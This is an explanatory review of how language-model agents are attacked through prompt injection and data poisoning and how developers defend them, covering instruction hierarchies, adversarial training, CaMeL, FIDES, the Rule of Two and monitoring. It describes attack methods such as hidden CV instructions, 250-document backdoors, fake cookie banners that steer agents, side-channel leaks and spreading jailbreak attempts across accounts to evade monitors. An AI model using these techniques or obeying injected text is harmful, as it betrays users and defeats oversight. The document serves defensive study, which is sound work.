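Developers therefore train language models instead to follow instructions only from the right people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy. The software labels every part of the prompt with its source, and the model learns to prioritise the system's rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally text from tools, such as web pages and emails. In the recruitment example, the developer would train the model on many CVs with hidden instructions and reward it for scoring each CV as the recruiter had asked.

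Spotlighting is a cheaper method that needs no training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, so "approve this candidate" becomes "approve^this^candidate", and the developer tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. The mark appears throughout a long document, not just at its ends. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, so it looks nothing like the developer's instructions, but only capable models can read it reliably.

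In Microsoft's tests, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Those attacks were not adaptive, and the search attack by Nasr and colleagues later got past spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

Attackers can also get round the labels by imitating them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that well-written software can keep the text of a CV inside its own labelled message. The software can't stop that text from imitating an official message, though, and the imitation may fool the model. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote a search result that resembled the target model's private reasoning, and the model treated the text as a conclusion it had already reached.

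### What stronger training achieves

MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke in 96% of scenarios, was trained on fairly simple examples. Its developers inserted an unrelated instruction into a document that accompanied an ordinary request, then trained the model to prefer the answer to the request over the answer to the instruction. Chen and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this method and tried to fix both.

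One was in the training objective. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it stays useful. MetaSecAlign's developers applied this penalty to documents that contained injections. On those documents, the original behaviour was to follow the injection, so the penalty held the model back from the very change they wanted. Chen and colleagues instead defined an ideal model, which responds to a document with an injection just as the original model responds to the same document without it:

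$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\,\cdot \mid \text{with injection}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\,\cdot \mid \text{without injection})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. Nobody has the ideal model, but developers who insert the injections themselves also have the clean documents, so they can calculate the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the result.

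The other weakness was that the attacks were too easy. Strong attacks on text take so long to find that Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier report of successful adversarial training against prompt injection. They had one language model write eight versions of each injection and another score them, and repeated this 30 times. Each training example therefore came from the best of 240 attempts against the latest version of the model. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) took 18 hours on 16 powerful processors. They then reused the attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again.

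They tested the larger model on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with the search attack from Nasr and colleagues, allowing 800 attempts per scenario. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the original model, 78.8% against a version trained with MetaSecAlign's method, and 8.8% against their own version. Without an attack, their version completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original. Their version also resisted more of the injections that closely resembled the user's task, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis while the agent was diagnosing a patient. These succeeded in 12.3% of cases, down from 58.8%.

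This is strong evidence, because the attacker adapted to the model and used methods that were not part of its training. It also shows that a model can become more secure without becoming less useful. But a persistent attacker still succeeded in seven of the 80 scenarios (8.8%). The main tests also excluded attackers who can see the model's weights, which the team has published. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks using the weights produce unreadable text that a filter can easily detect.

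The method also depends on telling the agent correctly which text to distrust, and on the agent never needing to follow instructions in that text. A recruiter can meet both conditions, but a user who wants an assistant to act on a colleague's email can't.

OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as the model defending against it. GPT-Red edits one web page, email or file that the defending model will read, and earns a reward if that model does what the attacker wanted. The defending model earns a reward for resisting and completing its original task, so each has to find new tactics as the other improves. OpenAI used about as much computing for this as for the corresponding stage of training its main models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in one test, but Wallace and colleagues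 still describe robustness as "far from solved".

### When more attacks make worse training

In early experiments with a single defending model, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow group of tricks. OpenAI dealt with this by training it against several models with different weaknesses, so that no single trick worked on all of them. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that suggests why this matters.

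The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy in at most 27.5%. Training on the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups.

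They attribute this to the tools rewording the same few tricks. Each tool had a check to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings learns to resist a few tricks very well but may remain open to others.

The experiment is too small to prove much by itself. The percentages stand for 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance, although the repeated pattern makes that less likely. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks. The two models were also trained on attacks from different tools. The larger collection gave the worse result of the two, but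 the comparison doesn't show that its size was the cause, or that training on it was worse than no training.

Training a model to resist some attacks may make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study that added automatically generated attacks to a model's adversarial training. The attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic, where training to recognise injections in tool output left early versions of a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted.

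But narrow training doesn't always backfire. *ToolHazard* (2026) describes a model trained on three attack strategies and tested on three others. The success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell from 37.19% to 26.92%, and training on all six strategies lowered it only slightly further, to 25.45%. So a model can learn something general from a few strategies, provided they differ enough. More discouragingly, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded after the model had trained on every strategy in the test.

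The Waterloo team's remedy was to sort successful attacks by technique and give the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. They also trained the agent to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. According to Zorz, standard fixed attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One of the trained models completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so it hadn't simply learned to abandon tasks whenever a document looked suspicious.

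### Poisoned training data

All these methods depend on the developer controlling what the model learns from, but language models learn from huge collections of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker does not need to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Many researchers had assumed this was necessary, which would make large models harder to poison.

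In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team added documents that began normally, then had a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to plant this backdoor, but 100 did not reliably work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

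An attacker can easily write 250 web pages, but getting them into a particular developer's training data is harder. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also among the least harmful kinds. Nobody knows whether the same number of pages would work on much larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

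Spot checks would almost certainly miss so few documents. If the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, a team that read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automatic filters can check every document and would probably catch those full of gibberish, but they are much less likely to catch well-written pages that all recommend the same insecure code.

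Checking where data comes from can stop some attacks without judging the content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some large image collections are lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01% of the images in one collection. The remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of each image when compiling the list and reject any download that doesn't match. This prevents later substitution, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized, and it doesn't catch images that were malicious from the start.

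A developer can also limit the effect of each poisoned example. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Suppose 35 out of 50 classifiers vote "spam" and 15 vote "not spam". Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, which would narrow the lead of 20 by two. Nine poisoned examples therefore can't change the result, whatever they contain. Protecting against 250 examples would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models, each trained on less than a five-hundredth of the data. That may be possible for a spam filter, but not for a large language model.

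If poisoned data gets into the training set, testing the finished model may not reveal the poisoning, since a backdoor can be undetectable without the attacker's key. A developer therefore has a better chance of stopping poisoning before training than of finding it afterwards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to make a successful attack less useful. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, a jailbreak can't easily extract that knowledge. This matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, run the model without the developer's filters, and retrain it to remove refusals.

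The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026. Its engineers had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage where the model learns from rewards. They removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

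Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, and gave each model three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

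The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still do most of what Moonshot was worried about. Writing an exploit mostly requires understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it. The test is Moonshot's own, but few developers publish a comparison with and without a safety measure, and this one shows a real but modest effect.

Removing data may work better for knowledge that is separate from a model's ordinary uses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and no noticeable loss of other abilities, and the gap persisted through 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material. But the models could still use the information when someone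 supplied it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find what its developer left out.

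## What can system design guarantee when the model is fooled?

A persistent attacker can fool even a well-trained model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

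Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, open the user's private files, and send messages. A stranger sends the user an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to find the user's tax return and forward it. The assistant reads this email while preparing a summary, and the model obeys. Whether the tax return gets sent now depends on the software around the model.

### The confused deputy

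A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using access the outsider doesn't have. For example, a stranger who can't open a user's tax return might get the user's AI assistant to open it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a larger example. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

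Ordinary programs can usually avoid this by checking who made each request and applying that person's permissions. A file server can refuse a stranger's request for the tax return because it receives that request separately from the user's. A language model receives both requests in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell whose instruction it is following. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and wants designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it.

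One recommended rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can write to the user but can't open the user's files or send messages in the user's name. While the stranger's email is in the prompt, the assistant should therefore be able to show the user a summary and do little else. Its privileges must also stay low while anything the model wrote after reading the email remains in the prompt, since the model may have copied the attacker's instructions into its own notes. The rule resembles a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. Under that model, a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer authorise important actions.

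Least privilege is the broader principle of giving a system only the access its current task needs. The agencies say that organisations often grant too much, for example by letting an email assistant write to any inbox, or by showing a calendar bot everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. They also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer applies. An assistant that is summarising email should not be able to send any, even if it will need to an hour later.

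### Removing one permission at a time

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a quick test. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes text that an attacker may have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant has all three, and stealing the tax return requires all three, so the designer can prevent the theft by removing any one. Other attacks do not need all three. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker may want to write to a colleague in the user's name, or to hide an urgent email from the user. The table applies three possible restrictions to four attacks on the assistant.

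| Attack | Reads only trusted senders | Can't open private files | Can't send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the tax return to a stranger | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve a payment | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Delete an urgent email | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Put a false statement in the summary | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

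To prevent the deletion, the designer must also remove the permission to delete, which is why Meta's third property covers every kind of change. A milder restriction, such as allowing messages only within the company, would stop the theft but not the fake request to a colleague.

Restricting the assistant to email from trusted senders stops everything in the table, but the assistant then can't summarise most of a normal inbox, and an attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach it. Meta allows some compromises, such as letting the assistant send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person approves the draft. An agent could also search the internet while it has no private data, then permanently switch off its outside communication before opening the company's files.

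Some tools that appear only to read data can also send it. If an agent can open any web address, it can put the contents of a private file into the address, and whoever runs the website receives them. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant therefore opens only addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself.

Meta gave no test results for the rule, but its central claim hardly needs testing. An assistant with no way to send messages can't send the tax return, even if an attacker fully controls the model. The guarantee fails if the developer has overlooked a way for the assistant to send data. It also covers only the most harmful results of prompt injection, and Meta says an agent that follows the rule can still misinform its user.

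### Two models with different permissions

A designer can also split the job between two models, so that the one with the tools never sees the stranger's text. Willison proposed this "dual LLM" design in 2023. One model is privileged, which means that it can use tools, and the other is quarantined, which means that it can only process text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a colleague, Ana, the delivery date from a supplier's latest email:

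1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the email. Ordinary software fetches it and stores it under a name such as EMAIL, without showing the privileged model what it contains.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the delivery date in EMAIL. The software stores the answer as DATE.
3. The privileged model, which still hasn't seen either text, asks the software to send DATE to Ana.
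4. The software replaces the name DATE with the stored answer and sends the message.

An instruction hidden in the email can fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools. The attacker can't add a step or change the recipient, because the privileged model chose the steps and the recipient without reading the email.

The attacker can still decide what the message says. Instead of a date, Ana might receive a request to approve a payment, or a prompt injection aimed at her own assistant. The software can prevent this by accepting only a date, but an attacker could still supply a wrong one. Longer answers are harder to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model drafting a full reply with access to the user's private files could hide the files' contents in the reply as invisible characters.

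### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads the email. For Ana's message, the program might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(from="supplier")
date = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
send_message(to="Ana", text=date)
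```

A fixed program prevents the attacker from adding steps, but sometimes the steps depend on untrusted data. Suppose the user says, "Send the budget to the address in the supplier's email." The program has to take the address from the email, so an attacker who can alter the email can choose who gets the budget, even though the user asked for every step.

CaMeL therefore also tracks where data came from. The software that runs the program attaches a record to each value, stating its source and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions. Before each action, the software checks these records against a policy. Here it would find that the address came from an outsider and that outsiders may not read the budget. It can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

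Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using a leading model of the time, completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and needed about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before CaMeL. The security specialist Bruce Schneier also thought CaMeL looked like an important advance (*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, 2025).

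The guarantee holds only if the user's request contains none of the attacker's text, the records of where data came from and the policies are correct, and the software that enforces them has no exploitable bugs. Even then, some information can leak. For example, if a program loads a picture from the attacker's website once for every unpaid bill in a private file, the attacker can count the visits to learn the number of unpaid bills without ever receiving the file. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two working leaks of this indirect kind against their own system.

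### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft researchers. A FIDES agent chooses one action at a time, as ordinary agents do, rather than having to fix its whole plan in advance. As the agent works, the software labels every piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it.

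When the model combines two sources, the result counts as trusted only if both sources were. The people who may read the result are those who may read both sources. If $R$ stands for the set of permitted readers, then

$$R(\text{summary}) = R(\text{file}) \cap R(\text{email}).$$

If only the user and Ana may read a file, and only the user and Ben may read an email, then only the user may read a summary of both. The software will not send the summary to Ana or Ben, whatever the model outputs.

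The same labels apply to the agent's own prompt. Once a stranger's email enters it, the whole prompt becomes untrusted and the agent is no longer allowed to take consequential actions. FIDES avoids this where possible by storing untrusted text under a name, as in the two-model design, and by limiting a quarantined model's answers to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without them, attacks succeeded against all the designs in the study, including FIDES, so the protection came from the policies, not the extra models. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. With the policies off, its additional machinery made it 6.3% worse.

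### Designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees, including the two-model design and the one behind CaMeL, which they call code-then-execute. The table adapts each design to the email assistant.

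| Design | How the assistant would work | What a malicious email or text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which doesn't read the email |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any email | Change the details the plan leaves open, such as the text of a message |
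| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each email and may only answer yes or no, for example to "Is this an invoice?" | Get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools passes the email's text along without seeing it | Change the text that the other model extracts or drafts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any email arrives | Change the text that the program handles |
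| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's request into a search, deletes the request, then has the model write up the results | Influence the search, if the user pasted in an attacker's text |

The paper presents ten case studies rather than benchmark results. One weakness they show is that a fixed plan is still unsafe if an attacker can misuse the actions in it. For example, an assistant that tidies files may commit to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker could still use them to find a confidential file and move it to a public drive.

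Map-reduce would suit the recruitment tool from the earlier sections. A separate copy of the model would read each CV and could return only a number from 1 to 10. Hidden text could still raise that candidate's own score, so the scores would be no more reliable, but it couldn't lower other candidates' scores or request their details.

All six designs work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. An agent that may have to do anything needs broad access, and nobody can say in advance which of its actions to rule out.

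### Agents that operate a screen

Many newer agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This makes a fixed plan much harder to write. An email tool has a named action for sending a message, but "click at this point on the screen" could send a message or delete one, depending on what is displayed there. The agent also has to look at the screen to find the button, and the screen may contain an attacker's text.

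In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with many branches before it saw anything. At each stage, one quarantined model describes the screen, and another uses that description to answer a question such as "Is a cookie banner visible?" Ordinary software then uses the yes or no answer to select a branch. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

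They report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On that basis, the restricted version completed 62 of the 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it completed only 31 (28%) at the first attempt. A user who doesn't want to check five results would get a success rate much closer to 28%.

An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Almost every plan for using the web includes a step to close cookie banners, so they made an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Attacks also got past two extra defences they tried, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and another that asked a second model for confirmation. Fixing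 the plan guarantees only that the agent takes approved actions, so *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) separately requires the results to stay within what the user authorised.

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found a more direct weakness in the same design. They asked an agent to upvote a post on a discussion site and planted content that misled the model that finds the button. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post, although its plan hadn't changed.

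Their own system, which they developed at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, handles one action at a time. In a web-based inbox it would work as follows:

1. The software covers everything that an outsider could have written, such as the text of emails, with labelled blanks. The Reply button and the names of folders stay visible.
2. The main model looks at the covered screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program states which blank to ask about, what kind of answer to accept and how to use it.
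3. A separate model reads the text behind the blank and answers. The main model never sees the answer.
4. Another model finds the right button or box on the covered screen, where no fake button can mislead it. The software inserts any text from the email last.

The main model writes a new program after every action, so it can respond to the page's current state more easily than it could with a fixed plan. Choudhary and colleagues ran the system on 400 web tasks with three recent models, five times each. It completed 53.55% of them on average, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for the version of CaMeL for screens. The new system used about 10% more tokens than the undefended agent and took roughly three times as long.

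They proved that, under their assumptions, an outsider's content can affect the agent's actions only in ways that the short programs allow. The main assumption is that the software covers everything an attacker controls. In the tests, people wrote the rules for this by hand for each of four websites, and one missed region would give the attacker a way in. The 6,000 runs measured usefulness when nobody was attacking, so only the proof supports the security claim. The effect on usefulness also varied around the average. At worst, the protection lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate on one website by 13.4 percentage points, while on another it raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 20.4 points.

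Another option for web browsers is to check the requests they send to websites instead of what happens on the screen. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, which applies its rules to these requests. Clicking "Delete" does nothing to an online inbox until the browser sends the request, so ceLLMate can block the request however the attacker disguised the button. Foerster and colleagues note that this is hard to extend to desktop programs, which have no equivalent place to check every action.

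### What the guarantees leave out

None of these designs can guarantee that what a stranger's email says is true. If a supplier's email gives false bank details and the user asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice, the assistant may pay a criminal while following its plan exactly. A false statement can also do harm when the assistant takes no action, because the user may act on a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people rely more on text that agents write, and note that CaMeL's developers explicitly left it aside.

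The labels can also be wrong. Most of the designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, but users paste in text from websites and emails that may contain an attacker's instructions. Narisetty and colleagues also mention that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate actions.

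Researchers have also done little testing of these systems against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues left systems with fixed plans out of their tests. That is reasonable where a design rules out an attack completely, but developers can make mistakes implementing it, and some systems still depend on a model's judgement. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of rules, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them as the task goes on. Its developers reported that it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1%.

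Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack, using text meant to persuade the model to loosen Progent's rules. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 24 of AgentDojo's tasks. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. They suggest that their wording was too mild to persuade the agent itself, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this approach, though they do not claim that the test settles the question.

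### Do the restrictions cost too much?

With Progent, the agent in that test completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Critics argue that these designs reduce usefulness even more on realistic work, and that the good results come from tasks that happen to suit a fixed plan.

Costa and colleagues give a definition that makes the problem precise. Let $A(d)$ be the set of all sequences of actions that would complete a task when the agent's files, emails and web pages contain the data $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be:

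$$\bigcap_{d} A(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

An agent that must fix a simple list of actions in advance can carry out "Send today's schedule to my boss". This task is data-independent, because the assistant always reads the calendar and then sends the result. The agent can't carry out "Do everything on my to-do list", because the actions depend on what is on the list.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. It adds 60 tasks that all require such a change, and each contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail these tasks. The table shows results for four designs that restrict the agent's actions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. Tool Filter lets the agent choose its tools at the start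 and disables the rest, and DRIFT starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack cases in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL stopped all the attacks but completed none of the tasks, the same result as a system that refuses every request. *AutoDojo* (2026), another test of defences, left CaMeL out of its experiments on these tasks because it would have needed extensive policies written for each group of tasks. A company that wanted to use CaMeL would have to write such policies too.

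The test is harsh in some ways. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, whereas a real assistant would get a mixture of tasks. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removes one way of completing an unusual task safely. But people routinely log in to websites and enter codes from emails, so an agent that can't do these things won't satisfy many users.

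The specially trained model MetaSecAlign did better on the same test, completing 55% of the tasks and letting through 9% of the attacks. But those attacks were fixed, and the same model had already failed against adaptive ones. So the owner has to choose between a useful agent with no guarantee and a restricted one that can't do some of its work.

Defenders of restriction reply that many products don't need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so fixing the plan in advance would make it little less useful. This is convincing for "Send my schedule to my boss" and less so for "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where the stranger's text has to determine what happens. For such cases, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can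 then try to fool the user.

Better engineering can also recover much of the loss. Choudhary and colleagues' agent came within two percentage points of the undefended agent by writing a new program for each action. It did far better than CaMeL when both worked on the same websites. Nobody has published its results on Li and colleagues' tasks, so it can't be compared directly with CaMeL's 0% there. Stronger models also help. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine models as planners on 17 tasks, the best completed 12, and the weaker ones often failed because they hadn't planned for unexpected screens.

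Replanning at every step can use many more tokens. Foerster and colleagues found that their fixed-plan version needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES needed 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history before each action. Choudhary and colleagues' figure of 10% suggests such a large increase isn't inevitable.

How much an owner loses by restricting an agent also depends on what they would otherwise do. A company that would never let an undefended agent handle its payroll loses nothing by using a restricted one that completes half the work. For someone who wants help choosing a restaurant, the same restrictions may be more trouble than they are worth.

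There is more evidence that companies recommend these ideas than that products use them. Microsoft and the developers of CaMeL have published their code, and Meta wrote its rule for working developers. In August, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) told business customers that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that security teams must check on whose behalf the agent is acting. This check is the standard remedy for a confused deputy, but the guide doesn't show how many customers apply it.

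## What does continuous monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Even a restricted agent has some permissions that an attacker can misuse, and many products have few restrictions. Their owners therefore also monitor them, with software or people looking for signs of an attack while the system is running. This helps only if the monitor recognises the attack before the assistant does something that can't be undone, such as sending the tax return.

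### What there is to watch

The most obvious things to check are the email assistant's inputs and outputs. One filter can check each email before the model reads it, and another can check the model's answer before the user sees it. Both filters depend partly on wording, which the attacker chooses.

Tool calls are harder to disguise. Blue41, a security project hosted at the Belgian university KU Leuven, recommends watching for abnormal behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it has never used before or retrieving far more data than usual. An assistant that normally reads emails and writes summaries would rarely need to open a tax file and write to a new address, however the attacker phrased the request. But if the user asks for something new, that will cause a false alarm. An attack that consists of ordinary actions may cause no alarm, as in the attack on the purchasing agent whose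 logs looked normal.

Failed tool calls can warn of an attack when the designer has limited the agent's permissions. If an assistant can't send email while summarising an inbox, an attempt to send one will fail without doing damage. The software can record the attempt, which warns the owner that the inbox may contain an injection. A single failed call proves little, because models make mistakes and websites go down. Repeated attempts to open files unrelated to the task are more suspicious.

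A company can also watch how an account behaves over time. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually needs many attempts, so even a poor classifier will flag some of them. Suppose a classifier catches only 10% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, and the company reviews every account with at least three flags in 100 prompts. It would then review 99.8% of attackers who make 100 attempts, but only about 0.015% of harmless users who send 100 prompts.

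That calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the errors are independent. A toxicologist's harmless questions may set off the same classifier every day. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, or succeed before the third flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an automated attack that got past the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute advised defenders to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic, because checking one exchange at a time is a poor defence against this attack.

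With indirect prompt injection, the account usually belongs to the victim, so closing it would punish the wrong person. A better sign of an attack is the same hidden instruction appearing in many users' inboxes.

### What happens after an alert

The right response to a flagged request depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. A harmless user flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer, which is less annoying than a refusal, and an attacker doesn't get the stronger model's help. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic blocks some requests outright, and it is working on reducing false alarms by using signs that an account is trustworthy.

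Slower responses include having staff read the conversation, closing the account and changing the product. Anthropic mentions adjusting a model's training or its standing instructions when monitoring reveals a problem.

Investigating an attack usually requires logs. A useful log for an email assistant would record what text the model read, where it came from, and every tool call, including those that failed. If a tax return leaked, the owner could trace the leak to a particular email and search for other users who had received that email. The log would contain a lot of private correspondence, so the owner would have to protect it too.

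### Classifiers trained from written rules

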